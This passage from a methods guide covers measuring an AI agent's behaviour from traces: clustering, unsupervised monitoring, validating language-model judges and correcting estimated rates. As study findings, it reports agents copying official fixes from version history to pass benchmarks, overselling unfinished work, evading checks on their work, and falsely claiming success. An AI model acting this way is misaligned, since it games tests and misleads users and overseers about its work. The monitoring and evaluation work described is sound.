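How often an agent uses each procedure serves as its fingerprint. Across ten agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, a classifier attributed unseen runs to the right agent 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. Accuracy barely changed when the test runs came from tasks the classifier had not seen, so it was not simply recognising the tasks. However, some agents were easy to recognise because their harness fixes most of the steps, and the classifier often confused GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus. Replacing a model with a similar one may therefore not be detectable from the steps alone.

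Oderinwale also measures the distance between two agents' distributions p and q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. A model trained on another model's runs was 0.25 from its teacher. Models of different generations in one family were 0.52 apart, and one model in two harnesses 0.53. That last figure seems to make the harness as important as the model, but it comes from Claude 3.5 alone, and one of its two harnesses follows the same procedure on every run. Most harness changes are much smaller than that.

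### How to make request types

The simplest method is to write a list of categories and have a language model assign each session to one. *Urania* (2025) cites earlier work that did this for chatbot conversations. A fixed list is easy to explain and lets the operator compare counts over time, but it only covers requests that somebody expected. The support agent's "everything else" type holds 4,000 sessions that the operator knows little about.

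Clustering can find categories in such a group. It starts with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) embedded the user messages from 100,000 conversations and sorted them into 20 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that needs the number of clusters in advance. GPT-4 then summarised the topic of each cluster from the 100 messages nearest its centre. *Clio* (2024) first has a model summarise the user's overall request, which removes much of the incidental wording. It then clusters the summaries and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy.

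Commercial tools now do something similar. Datadog's *Patterns* summarises each interaction, embeds the summary, reduces the embeddings to fewer dimensions with UMAP, and clusters them with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups and leaves the remaining points unassigned. A language model names the topics and arranges them in a hierarchy. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026), in its survey of the field, describes other methods that rely more heavily on language models, using them to generate topic labels and then refine them.

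### Why categories have to stay fixed

Clustering the same data twice can give different groups. *ibUMAP* (2026) ran UMAP and HDBSCAN five times on identical measurements of 56,962 biological cells. Typically, 21% of the cells changed cluster between two runs, and the number of clusters ranged from 37 to 45. Clustering text can be similarly unstable. Egger (2026) reports in *TriTopic* that standard topic-modelling tools often reach an agreement of only about 0.72 between runs, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no better than chance.

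The unassigned group is also unstable. In Egger's tests, BERTopic, a popular tool that combines UMAP and HDBSCAN, left an average of 18.8% of documents without a topic. For the support agent, that would be 7,520 sessions. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (Compton, 2025) ran BERTopic 1,140 times with varying settings, and the unassigned group in the larger of two text collections ranged from about 42,000 to 62,000 sentences.

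Some collections give stable results. In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), five of six runs on about 271,000 Reddit documents produced the same six clusters. But the remaining run produced twelve, so an operator comparing it with any of the others would see the number of topics double or halve.

Clustering the traces again each month makes rates incomparable between months. Suppose the first month's clustering puts all 12,000 refund requests in one group, and the agent checks eligibility in 94% of them. In the second month, neither the customers nor the agent change, but the algorithm moves 3,000 requests about damaged goods into a new "complaints" group. If the agent checks eligibility in 85% of those 3,000 sessions and 97% of the other 9,000, the rate for "refunds" rises from 94% to 97%, which the operator would mistake for an improvement in the agent.

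Fixing the random seed (the number that determines an algorithm's random choices) doesn't solve this. It made the *ibUMAP* runs identical only because the data were identical too, and next month's messages will be new.

Operators usually separate discovery from measurement. The operator clusters a sample once, reads examples from each group, merges or splits groups where needed, and writes a definition for each resulting type. From then on, the types don't change, and a classifier with a fixed model version and prompt assigns every session to one of them or to "other". The operator can check whether the classifier has changed by rerunning it each month on a few hundred hand-labelled messages.

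Clustering can still run in the background to find new topics. If "other" grows, or a new cluster turns out to be a real category, the operator adds the missing category to a new version of the list and reclassifies the baseline window, so that both periods use the same definitions. Datadog suits this purpose because it compares topic shares across runs and marks new topics. But such a tool shouldn't hold the definitions, because Datadog analyses at most 5,000 traces per run, and changing its clustering instruction after a successful run deletes the topics saved from earlier runs.

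### Sorting by the request alone

Request types should depend only on the input. The specification estimates how the agent responds to each type of request, so if the response helps determine the type, some differences in the agent's behaviour will be recorded as differences between requests.

Suppose the operator clusters sessions by a summary of the whole session instead of by the customer's request. Sessions in which the agent checked the refund rules may form one group, "refund eligibility", and the 720 in which it didn't may form another, "quick refunds". The check rate is then 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. If the agent later skips the check twice as often, both rates stay the same and "quick refunds" grows from 720 sessions to 1,440. The behaviour shift looks like an input shift, as if more customers had started asking for quick refunds.

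LMSYS-Chat-1M clustered only what users wrote, and Datadog has an option to do the same. But customers' later messages also depend on what the agent said. For example, a customer writes "here is the photograph" because the agent asked for one. Using only the first message and the order record avoids this, but it misses the request when a customer starts with "hello" or asks for a refund only after learning that the parcel is lost. One compromise is to use the first message that contains a request and to report separately how often customers add another request later.

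### Finding behaviours that nobody listed

Features and rubrics measure only what somebody thought to define. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, where some agents found the official fix in the repository's version history and copied it. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, labelled one such action "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after receiving a report that described the exploit.

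Their alternative, called unsupervised monitoring, compares groups of traces and shows a person where they differ. Hodoscope splits each run into single actions, and a language model summarises each action in two lines: what the agent did and why, without the names of files or libraries. The program embeds the summaries and places them on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions lie close together. For each group g of G groups, it estimates the density f_g of actions at every point p and computes

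Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(G − 1)) · Σ f_h(p), summed over the other groups h.

A high value means the group does something there that the others rarely do. The program then suggests a review order that favours points with high values and spreads the selection across the map.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on more than 63,000 actions from three sources. The first, Commit0, is a benchmark that removes code from a repository and asks agents to rewrite it. The second, ImpossibleBench, consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The third is a comparison of the model iQuest with four others on SWE-bench. The table gives the average number of actions a reviewer would have to read to reach the first confirmed case of misbehaviour.

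| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Comparing groups mattered most on ImpossibleBench, where only 1.1% of the actions were misbehaviour. On Commit0, random reading would have found a case after six actions, but nobody had known to look there. The study's one new discovery was that agents on Commit0 could recover the deleted code from the version history. After the maintainers removed that history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. This is strong confirmation because it comes from new runs rather than the same traces.

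The method needs a comparison group and works less well for misbehaviour that is equally common in all groups. Very rare behaviours may not form a visible cluster. For the support agent, useful comparisons include the weeks before and after a prompt change, and one shop against the others. The operator should compare sessions of the same request type, because otherwise the map will mostly show that one shop gets more refund requests.

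*Insights Generator* automates more of the search. A coordinating agent sends out "Scouts", each of which typically reads 50 to 200 traces and proposes patterns, including steps that the agent should have taken but didn't. "Investigators" then check one pattern each across the corpus. They have a cheaper model extract the relevant feature from the traces, compare groups such as successful and failed runs, and record which traces show the pattern. The report includes only confirmed patterns, each with its prevalence and quotations. For example, when agents wrote Python code to answer expert-level questions, 94 of the 112 failed runs had code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model.

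In a test of the reports, software engineers had 90 minutes to improve an agent for spreadsheet tasks. The agent originally passed 27.0% of the tasks. It reached 57.4% with reports from Insights Generator and 43.2% with reports from a simpler system of coding agents. Each group had six engineers. On a harder benchmark of professional tasks, the scores were 20.5% with Insights Generator and 18.4% with the simpler system, a gap that could be due to chance. Experts rated the two systems' individual findings almost equally. These results show that the reports can help people improve an agent, but the experiments did not test whether the stated prevalences, which a specification depends on, are accurate.

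### Confirming patterns on new traces

Testing a pattern on the whole corpus guards against generalising from a handful of traces, but the pattern may still be due to chance, because the traces that suggested it also count as evidence for it. The corpora in the *Insights Generator* study contained between 236 and 296 traces, so a Scout that read 200 of them had already read most of the corpus.

Comparing many features makes the problem worse. Suppose the operator compares two versions of the support agent on 200 features that don't actually differ. At the usual 5% significance level, about ten will seem to differ. If the operator tests those ten again on new traces, on average only 0.5 will seem to differ again.

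For this reason, the operator should add a discovered pattern to the specification only after confirming it on traces that were not used to find it. The operator could search for patterns in sessions from 100 of the shops and keep the other 100 to confirm them. Splitting by shop is better than splitting sessions at random, because a quirk of one shop would otherwise appear in both halves.

The definition has to be final before the operator looks at the second half. Suppose that in the first half the agent skips the check more often when a customer threatens to leave a bad review, in 30 of 200 such sessions (15%) against 6% overall. In the second half, it does so in 14 of 200 (7%). The operator should then drop the pattern, or at least not report 15%. Adjusting the definition until the pattern also appears in the second half would turn that half into discovery data. A busy deployment soon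 produces new data, and the support agent gets another 40,000 sessions in the next four weeks.

### Choosing which features to keep

Discovery can produce hundreds of features, and some will be mostly noise. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* describes the most thorough published procedure for filtering them, although it aims to find traits that a model shows wherever it runs. The study started with 345,667 public benchmark trajectories, removed unsuitable runs, and then sampled at most 30 from each combination of model, task and harness. This left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models, 12 task categories and 50 harnesses.

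Each trajectory yielded 318 features. A language model labelled short quotations from every step using ten categories of behaviour, such as planning, executing and reflecting. These labels gave 211 functional features, which measure how often each behaviour occurs, which behaviours share a step, which follows which, and where in the run they appear. The other 107 features are linguistic and come mainly from a dictionary program that counts categories of words, such as pronouns or expressions of certainty.

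A model that ran mainly on research tasks might seem to plan a lot only because research requires it. To remove such effects, the researchers fitted the following model to each feature:

yᵢ = μ + α(task) + β(harness) + γ(model) + eᵢ.

yᵢ is the feature's value in run i, μ is a constant, and eᵢ is whatever the other terms don't explain. The equation needs the model term because, without it, the estimated effect of a harness that ran mostly with one model would include that model's habits. The estimated task and harness effects were then subtracted, and three filters were applied.

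| Filter | What it asks | Minimum | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half reliability | Do two random halves of a model's runs on a task give similar averages? | 0.7 | 179 |
| Consistency across tasks | Do the models that score high on one task also score high on others? | 0.3 | 118 |
| Share of variance due to the model | How much of the variation lies between models and not between runs of one model? | 0.10 | 79 |

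For split-half reliability, the researchers correlated the averages of the two halves across all model-task pairs. Half the data gives a noisier average than all of it, so they corrected the correlation r to 2r/(1 + r). A correlation of 0.54 between halves is therefore just enough to pass. The third minimum is low, because a feature can pass even if 90% of its variation lies between runs of the same model.

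Factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated features, reduced the remaining 79 features to six factors. Two are functional: planful (states what it will do next at almost every step) and deliberate (analyses what it has seen before acting). The other four are linguistic: talkative (full sentences instead of terse notes), responsible ("we", "you", "please"), energetic ("let me check") and absolutist ("never", "always"). Both functional factors reappeared all twelve times when the whole procedure was repeated with one task category left out at a time. The linguistic factors were less stable, and absolutist was the least stable. The factors had little relation to the models' self-descriptions in personality questionnaires.

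The functional factors may not measure what their names suggest. On a sample of 56 steps, the labelling model and a human annotator agreed only weakly (kappa 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). A model that mislabels steps consistently can still produce features that separate agents reliably, but "planful" may measure something other than planning. The data also come from benchmark runs, and the sample balances successes and failures where possible, so its frequencies do not describe real traffic.

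A single deployment can reuse the first filter. The support agent has 60 refund sessions per shop. The operator can split them at random into two groups of 30, compute the check rate in each, and correlate the two rates across the 200 shops. The differences between shops are real and worth reporting if this correlation is high, and mostly noise if it is low. If every shop had a true rate of 94%, for example, the correlation would be close to zero, even though the overall rate would be very precise.

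The other two filters compare models, so they need traces from several. An operator who has run several versions of an agent could compare those instead, using the adjustment to allow for differences in request types. But the filters shouldn't decide what goes in a specification, because they would remove features that belong there. The support agent checks eligibility almost only in refund sessions, so this feature could fail the consistency filter. If every version checked equally often, the feature would also fail the third filter, and the operator would lose the figure that the shops most want to keep stable.

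## Labelling behaviours with a language-model judge and correcting its errors

Few operators can have people read all 12,000 refund sessions to label the features that rules can't compute, so a language-model judge reads most of them. The judge makes mistakes, and if the behaviour is rare, its false alarms can outnumber the real cases. The operator therefore needs human labels too, first to refine the judge's instructions and then to measure and correct its errors.

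This section again uses the example of the broken refund promise, where the agent tells the customer that a refund is on its way but no `issue_refund` call succeeds. We use "the judge's label" to mean the judge's decision about the promise combined with the rule's check of the payment.

### Writing and testing the rubric

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, many of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that evaluates AI models), describe a general procedure in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (2026). The steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, narrow the question, build the detector, validate it and use the results.

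Their running example shows why the researchers read the logs early. Some agents scored unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges, and the researchers found in the logs that these agents had refused parts of the task. A keyword search found only some of the refusals, so the researchers wrote a rubric for a judge with four categories, ranging from no refusal to persistent refusal.

For a single behaviour, building and validating the judge comes down to six steps:

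1. Define the behaviour as a question that a reader can answer from one session.
2. Write a rubric that includes borderline cases.
3. Label a random sample of sessions by hand.
4. Run the judge on the same sessions, read every disagreement and revise the rubric.
5. Freeze the rubric, the prompt, the judge's model version and its settings.
6. Label a new random sample by hand and compare it with the judge's labels.

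Most of the effort goes into borderline cases. For broken promises, the rubric might decide them as follows, assuming no refund went through.

| What the agent wrote | Broken promise? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You'll get your money back once the shop approves it" | No | It states a condition |
| "Refunds usually take five days" | No | It describes refunds in general |
| "Your refund is on its way", corrected two messages later | Yes | The customer may already have relied on it |
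| "I've refunded you", after `issue_refund` timed out | Yes | The trace already contained the error |

Another operator could reasonably decide the third case differently and get a different rate, so the rubric is part of the rate's definition. Dubois and colleagues recommend putting everything that affects the label in the rubric and only the process in the prompt, so that people and the judge apply the same definition. They also advise asking the judge to explain its decision before labelling and to cite the relevant part of the transcript, which reduces claims about things that never happened. The prompt should state clearly that the task is to grade a transcript, because judges sometimes continue the agent's task instead.

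People should label the sessions without seeing the judge's answers. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of instructions written for agents, a model proposed labels for two sets of items, and a researcher reviewed them and changed 8.4% in one set and 4.0% in the other. The study does not count the researcher's agreement with the other labels as evidence of reliability, because a proposed label can influence the reviewer. For another 1,000 items, the model labelled independently, and the researcher then settled each disagreement.

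The last step needs new sessions, just as confirming a discovered pattern does. The refusal judge reached an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 hand-labelled samples. While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed agents that gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable, so they widened one definition and compared the judge with the validation set again. This improved the rubric, but a score on that set no longer measures how well the judge will do on new sessions. Changing the judge model also requires a new validation, because models can apply the same rubric differently.

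### Finding incidents and estimating rates

How accurate the judge has to be depends on what the labels are for. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deletes databases. Deletions are rare, so people can check every flagged case and discard the false alarms, and the judge mainly needs to miss as few deletions as possible. If the labels are used to estimate how often something happens, both false alarms and missed cases matter, because either can bias the estimate.

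Their own data show the difference. They checked the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline customers, for faults such as an answer key that contradicted the airline's policy. They compared their manual review with a review by Amazon and with two judges.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Also flagged by Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | 25 | 25 |
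| Amazon | 24 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 |

GPT-5 works well here as a search tool. A person who reads its 35 candidates finds 23 of the 25 faulty tasks and discards the other 12 candidates. But GPT-5 greatly overestimates how common faulty tasks are, at 70% compared with the manual figure of 50%.

The two human reviews, by contrast, give almost the same rate, 50% and 48%, but disagree about nine tasks. These disagreements nearly cancel out in the total, so a rate can be fairly accurate even if many of its labels are doubtful. They also show that "true rate" can only mean the rate that particular people would find with a particular rubric. For a subjective behaviour, the operator should have at least two people label the same sessions and report how often they agree.

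### A study of 8,600 coding sessions

In 2026, the AI research organisation Transluce used this approach to judge 8,600 coding-agent sessions from real use, taken from the public dataset SWE-chat and from its own internal traffic. Its researchers measured two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when its messages would lead a reasonable user to believe that the work is more complete or better tested than the evidence in the session supports. Monitor evasion is when the agent weakens or bypasses a check on its work without permission.

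To build each rubric, the researchers gave Claude Fable a plain description of the behaviour, annotated transcripts, and example rubrics for unrelated behaviours. They reviewed its draft and rewrote it where necessary. Under the overselling rubric, the judge collects the agent's claims, looks for the evidence behind each one, and excludes cases where the agent openly stated the gap in evidence. An agent that says "all tests pass" without having run any is overselling, whether or not it meant to mislead. The judge also marks close decisions as tough calls and flags cases as severe if they have serious consequences or involve blatant misconduct.

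The researchers ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read the cases labelled severe, and compared the results with a small hand-labelled set. After revising the rubrics several times, they had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the best argument against each severe label and decide whether the label should stand. They read the cases where it disagreed with the label and revised the rubrics again. The final judge was Claude Opus 5.

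The study found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. The 1.9% figure refers to the SWE-chat sessions in one part of the write-up and to all 8,600 sessions in another, so it is unclear which sessions it covers.

The researchers mainly checked for false alarms among severe cases, which is sensible because false alarms distort a low rate most. A judge that wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless sessions would produce a rate of 1.8% even if no agent had oversold its work. The researchers read flagged cases, which makes an error that large unlikely. But the write-up gives no error rates for the judge, so readers cannot correct the 1.8%. Reviewing flagged cases also cannot reveal the cases that the judge missed. The researchers acknowledge that misleading omissions are hard to detect, because the judge has to check the whole transcript for something that isn't there.

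A second model also can't reveal mistakes that both models make. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), which describes a system for measuring content on a large platform, acknowledges a similar problem. It uses an LLM's labels as the reference for a cheaper scoring model, so comparing the two doesn't show the errors they share.

Transluce warns against using its results to rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit review rules. Many other sessions had no review to evade. A model that worked mostly for this user would look worse than an identical model used elsewhere. To compare models fairly, researchers would have to run them on the same tasks.

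### Correcting the observed rate

The operator can correct for the judge's errors by using a validation sample to estimate its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share the judge flags among sessions with the behaviour, and specificity is the share it leaves unflagged among sessions without it.

Let θ be the true rate and p the share of sessions that the judge flags. The flagged sessions are a mix of real cases and false alarms:

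p = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms with θ gives

p = θ · (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges. The formula requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, meaning the judge is more likely to flag a real case than a harmless one.

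Suppose the judge flags 4% of the support agent's refund sessions, or 480 of 12,000, and has a sensitivity of 90%. The corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity.

| Specificity | False alarms among the 480 | Estimated true rate | Sessions with a broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 116 | 3.4% | 404 |
| 98% | 235 | 2.3% | 273 |
| 97% | 356 | 1.1% | 138 |
| 96% | 480 | 0% | 0 |

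Lowering the specificity from 98% to 97% halves the estimate. Sensitivity matters much less. At 98% specificity, lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Specificity matters more because over 11,700 sessions have no broken promise and fewer than 300 have one, so even a small error rate in the larger group produces many false alarms.

For this judge, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below about 17%. Above that, missed cases outnumber false alarms, so the observed rate is too low.

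### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The operator knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity only from the validation sample, and that uncertainty carries over into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

Var(θ) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² · se(1 − se)/m₁ ] / (se + sp − 1)².

Here se is the sensitivity, sp is the specificity, and n is the number of sessions with only a judge's label. Of the hand-labelled sessions, m₀ don't have the behaviour and m₁ do. The three terms in the square brackets are, in order, the uncertainty from the judged sessions, the specificity and the sensitivity.

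Suppose people label a random 1,000 of the 12,000 refund sessions and find a broken promise in 23. If those labels put the judge's specificity at 98% and its sensitivity at 90%, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 2.3% plus or minus 1.1 percentage points. Uncertainty about the specificity accounts for almost four fifths of the variance. An operator who ignored the judge's errors would report 4% plus or minus 0.4 points, a much narrower interval that doesn't contain the corrected estimate. Both intervals treat sessions as independent, and would be wider if they accounted for the similarity of sessions from the same shop.

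A small validation sample can also make a judge look perfect. If the judge raises no false alarms in 200 harmless sessions, its specificity could still be as low as 98.5%, which would produce about 180 false alarms in 12,000 sessions. Showing that specificity is at least 99.9% takes about 3,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect judgment to each group before computing the variance, to avoid intervals that are too narrow.

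Dubois and colleagues used 25% of their dataset as the validation sample, but they list the sample's size as an open question. An operator estimating a rate can use the variance formula to calculate how many labels a given precision requires. Precision depends much more on the number of labels than on their share of the traffic.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's rate and subtracts the judge's average error, measured on sessions that people have also labelled. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimate as

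θ = p − (1/m) · Σⱼ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ),

where Ŷⱼ is the judge's label for session j, Yⱼ is the human label, and m is the number of sessions with both. In the sample of 1,000, the judge flags 40 sessions and people find 23 broken promises. The judge's rate is therefore 1.7 points too high, and subtracting this from 4% gives 2.3%.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge contributes:

θ = (human rate in the sample) + λ · (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in the sample).

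The estimate doesn't use the judge's labels when λ is 0, and it is the same as plain PPI when λ is 1. The operator picks the λ that minimizes the variance, about 0.47 in this example. The next table gives the precision of each method with the same 1,000 human labels, calculated from the formulas in Lee et al. and Chen et al.

| Method | 95% interval around 2.3% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 0.9 points |
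| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ± 1.1 points |
| PPI | ± 1.0 points |
| PPI++ | ± 0.7 points |

In this case, two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than ignoring the judge's 11,000 other labels. Half of the judge's flags are wrong, so correcting them adds more uncertainty than the extra sessions remove. PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge's labels less weight. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than the correction for sensitivity and specificity. They also prove that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as the most efficient estimator for this design.

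Lee and colleagues also found that using a judge doesn't always make the estimate more precise. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and with all seven the corrected estimate was less precise than one from human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. Their formula implies that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from human labels alone, whatever the true rate.

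#### What each method assumes

PPI assumes that the hand-labelled sessions are a random sample of the traffic in question, or that the operator has weighted them to match it. The correction for sensitivity and specificity assumes only that those two figures are the same in the hand-labelled sessions and the traffic, so it still works if the behaviour becomes more common.

Suppose broken promises rise to 10% of refund sessions in a later month, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge then flags 10.8% of sessions. Subtracting the old average error of 1.7 points gives 9.1%, while correcting for sensitivity and specificity gives the true rate of 10%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. When only the true rate differed between the two sets, PPI became biased but their method did not.

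However, specificity may change too. If more customers ask about refunds that still need the shop's approval, the agent will write more conditional promises, and the judge may mistake some of them for real ones. Its specificity then falls even though the judge is unchanged. The safest choice is therefore to label a new random sample whenever the traffic or the agent changes, and to use PPI++. Until new labels are available, using old ones with the other correction is a reasonable stopgap.

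### Comparing two versions of an agent

Reusing one validation sample is riskiest in comparisons. Suppose a new prompt makes the support agent wordier but leaves the true rate of broken promises at 2.3%. The judge's specificity is 98% on the old version's sessions and 97% on the new version's. The judge flags 5.0% of the new sessions, and correcting that rate with the old version's figures gives 3.4%, so the operator would wrongly conclude that broken promises had risen by about half.

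*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this problem using Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags real and harmless cases equally often. The correction divides by J, so a lower J magnifies any error in the other figures.

The judge Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions, with a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. In one of the biology comparisons, correcting both models' results with the judge's error rates on one model gave a confident result in the wrong direction. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting both with shared error rates gave a worse comparison than not correcting.

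Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. Checking whether the models can share a validation sample requires labels from both, so sharing one saves much less labelling than hoped.

J alone isn't enough to assess a judge of rare behaviours. The judge of broken promises has a high J, 0.88, but half of its flags are wrong. The operator should also compare the judge's false-alarm rate with the observed rate. If the two are close, as they are here (2% and 4%), the corrected rate will be imprecise. A report should give the raw and corrected rates, the judge's error rates, the number of sessions used to estimate them, and how the operator chose those sessions.

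### Two-stage labelling

In a random sample of 1,000 sessions, people spend most of their time on the 977 without a broken promise. They can get more from the same effort by choosing sessions according to the judge's label. Suppose they read 300 of the 480 flagged sessions and 700 of the 11,520 unflagged ones. They find 153 broken promises in the first group and 2 in the second. The estimate is then

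0.04 × 153/300 + 0.96 × 2/700 = 2.3%,

with an interval of roughly plus or minus 0.5 points, compared with 0.7 for PPI++ on a random sample.

The operator has to account for the sampling when computing the judge's error rates. Without weighting, this sample gives a sensitivity of 99% (153 of 155) and a specificity of 83% (698 of 845). Weighting each session by the inverse of its chance of selection changes sensitivity to 88% and specificity to 98%. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also sampled by judge verdict, so it reports precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (sensitivity) for each class. It omits overall accuracy, which would mostly reflect how many sessions of each type the researchers selected.

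When the judge costs too much to run on every session, a cheaper filter can select candidates for it. *TraceDance* uses short programs that search for signs such as a tool error followed by an identical call, without using a language model. For each requested behaviour, these programs made an average of 128,297 session scans and selected 706 candidates. A small model then checked the candidates, and the system built an average of 40 test cases from the confirmed ones. With a budget of 10 million tokens, *TraceDance* found an average of 57 sessions with the behaviour, compared with 37 for a keyword filter and 17 for a model that read sessions directly. In a sample of 100 finished test cases, two human annotators both confirmed the behaviour in 84.

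This finds examples efficiently, but the counts can't be used as rates because the system stops once it has enough cases and its filters miss some kinds of cases more than others. To measure how much the filters miss, the researchers had a model read several hundred sessions directly and checked how many of the confirmed cases the filters had also found.

| Behaviour | Cases found by reading | Also found by the filter |
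|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a whole file after an editing conflict | 8 | 8 (100%) |
| Claiming success despite unresolved problems | 67 | 42 (63%) |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction to correct an error | 41 | 31 (76%) |

The filter for false claims of success matched only reassurance that followed a tool error, so it missed cases where the user had reported the problem and no tool had failed. If those cases became more common, the filtered count would barely change.

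For this reason, the operator has to sample the rejected sessions before quoting a rate. Suppose a filter selects refund sessions in which the support agent's replies contain the word "refund" and there was no successful payment. It selects 1,500 of the 12,000 refund sessions, and careful review confirms 200 broken promises, a rate of 1.7%. People then read a random 500 of the 10,500 rejected sessions and find four more broken promises, with wording such as "you'll have your money back by Friday". That suggests the filter missed about 84 cases in total and raises the estimated rate to 2.4%. Because the sample contains only four cases, the 95% interval for the rate is wide, from about 1.9% to 3.5%. If the sample had contained none, the filter could still have missed up to about 63 cases.

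The operator can reduce this uncertainty by reading more of the rejected sessions that seem likely to contain the behaviour. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) does this on a content platform, where a risk score determines how likely each item is to enter the sample. It uses weights to correct for the unequal chances of selection and never treats the score as a label. An inaccurate score therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as every item has some chance of selection.

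## Estimating rates, spreads and rare events

Once the features are defined and the judge's errors are corrected, the operator can start to fill in the specification's figures. Each figure needs a margin of error, which is usually harder to estimate than the figure itself. Escalation is a convenient example because a rule can count it without a judge.

### Rates by request type

The support agent escalates 2% of order-status sessions, 15% of refund sessions and 20% of the rest. Weighting these rates by the share of each type gives the overall rate:

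0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.7%.

The overall escalation rate of 7.7% amounts to 3,080 escalations in the baseline window, but no type of request has a rate close to it. A shop that planned with this rate would expect almost four times the true number of escalations from order-status questions and about half the true number from refunds. Order-status questions make up 60% of sessions but only 16% of escalations, so the people who take over from the agent mostly deal with refunds.

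The overall rate can also stay the same while the agent changes. Suppose the agent began to escalate 4% of order-status sessions and 11% of refund sessions. Another 480 customers with a simple question would have to wait for a person, 480 fewer customers with a refund problem would reach one, and the overall rate would still be 7.7%. The specification should therefore store the rate for each type and the weights. The operator can compute the overall rate from these, but can't recover them from the overall rate.

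### Allowing for sessions that resemble each other

For a rate p measured in n independent sessions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). With a rate of 7.7% in 40,000 sessions, the margin is plus or minus 0.26 percentage points. This is too narrow because sessions from the same shop resemble each other, so they aren't independent. For example, a shop that sells made-to-measure furniture will probably see more escalations than one that sells socks.

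Let σ² be the variance of one session's outcome, m the number of sessions per shop, and ρ the correlation between two sessions from the same shop. The number of escalations in one shop then has the variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the sessions were independent, the variance would be just mσ². The factor in brackets is the design effect. With 200 sessions per shop and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The effective sample size is therefore 40,000 / 10.95, or about 3,650, and the margin of error grows by a factor of √10.95, from 0.26 to 0.86 points.

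Here, a correlation of only 0.05 means that the shops' true escalation rates have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The next table assumes the same correlation within each request type.

| Request type | Sessions | Escalated | Margin if independent | Margin with correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 24,000 | 2% | ± 0.18 points | ± 0.47 points |
| Refund | 12,000 | 15% | ± 0.64 points | ± 1.27 points |
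| Other | 4,000 | 20% | ± 1.24 points | ± 1.73 points |
| All | 40,000 | 7.7% | ± 0.26 points | ± 0.86 points |

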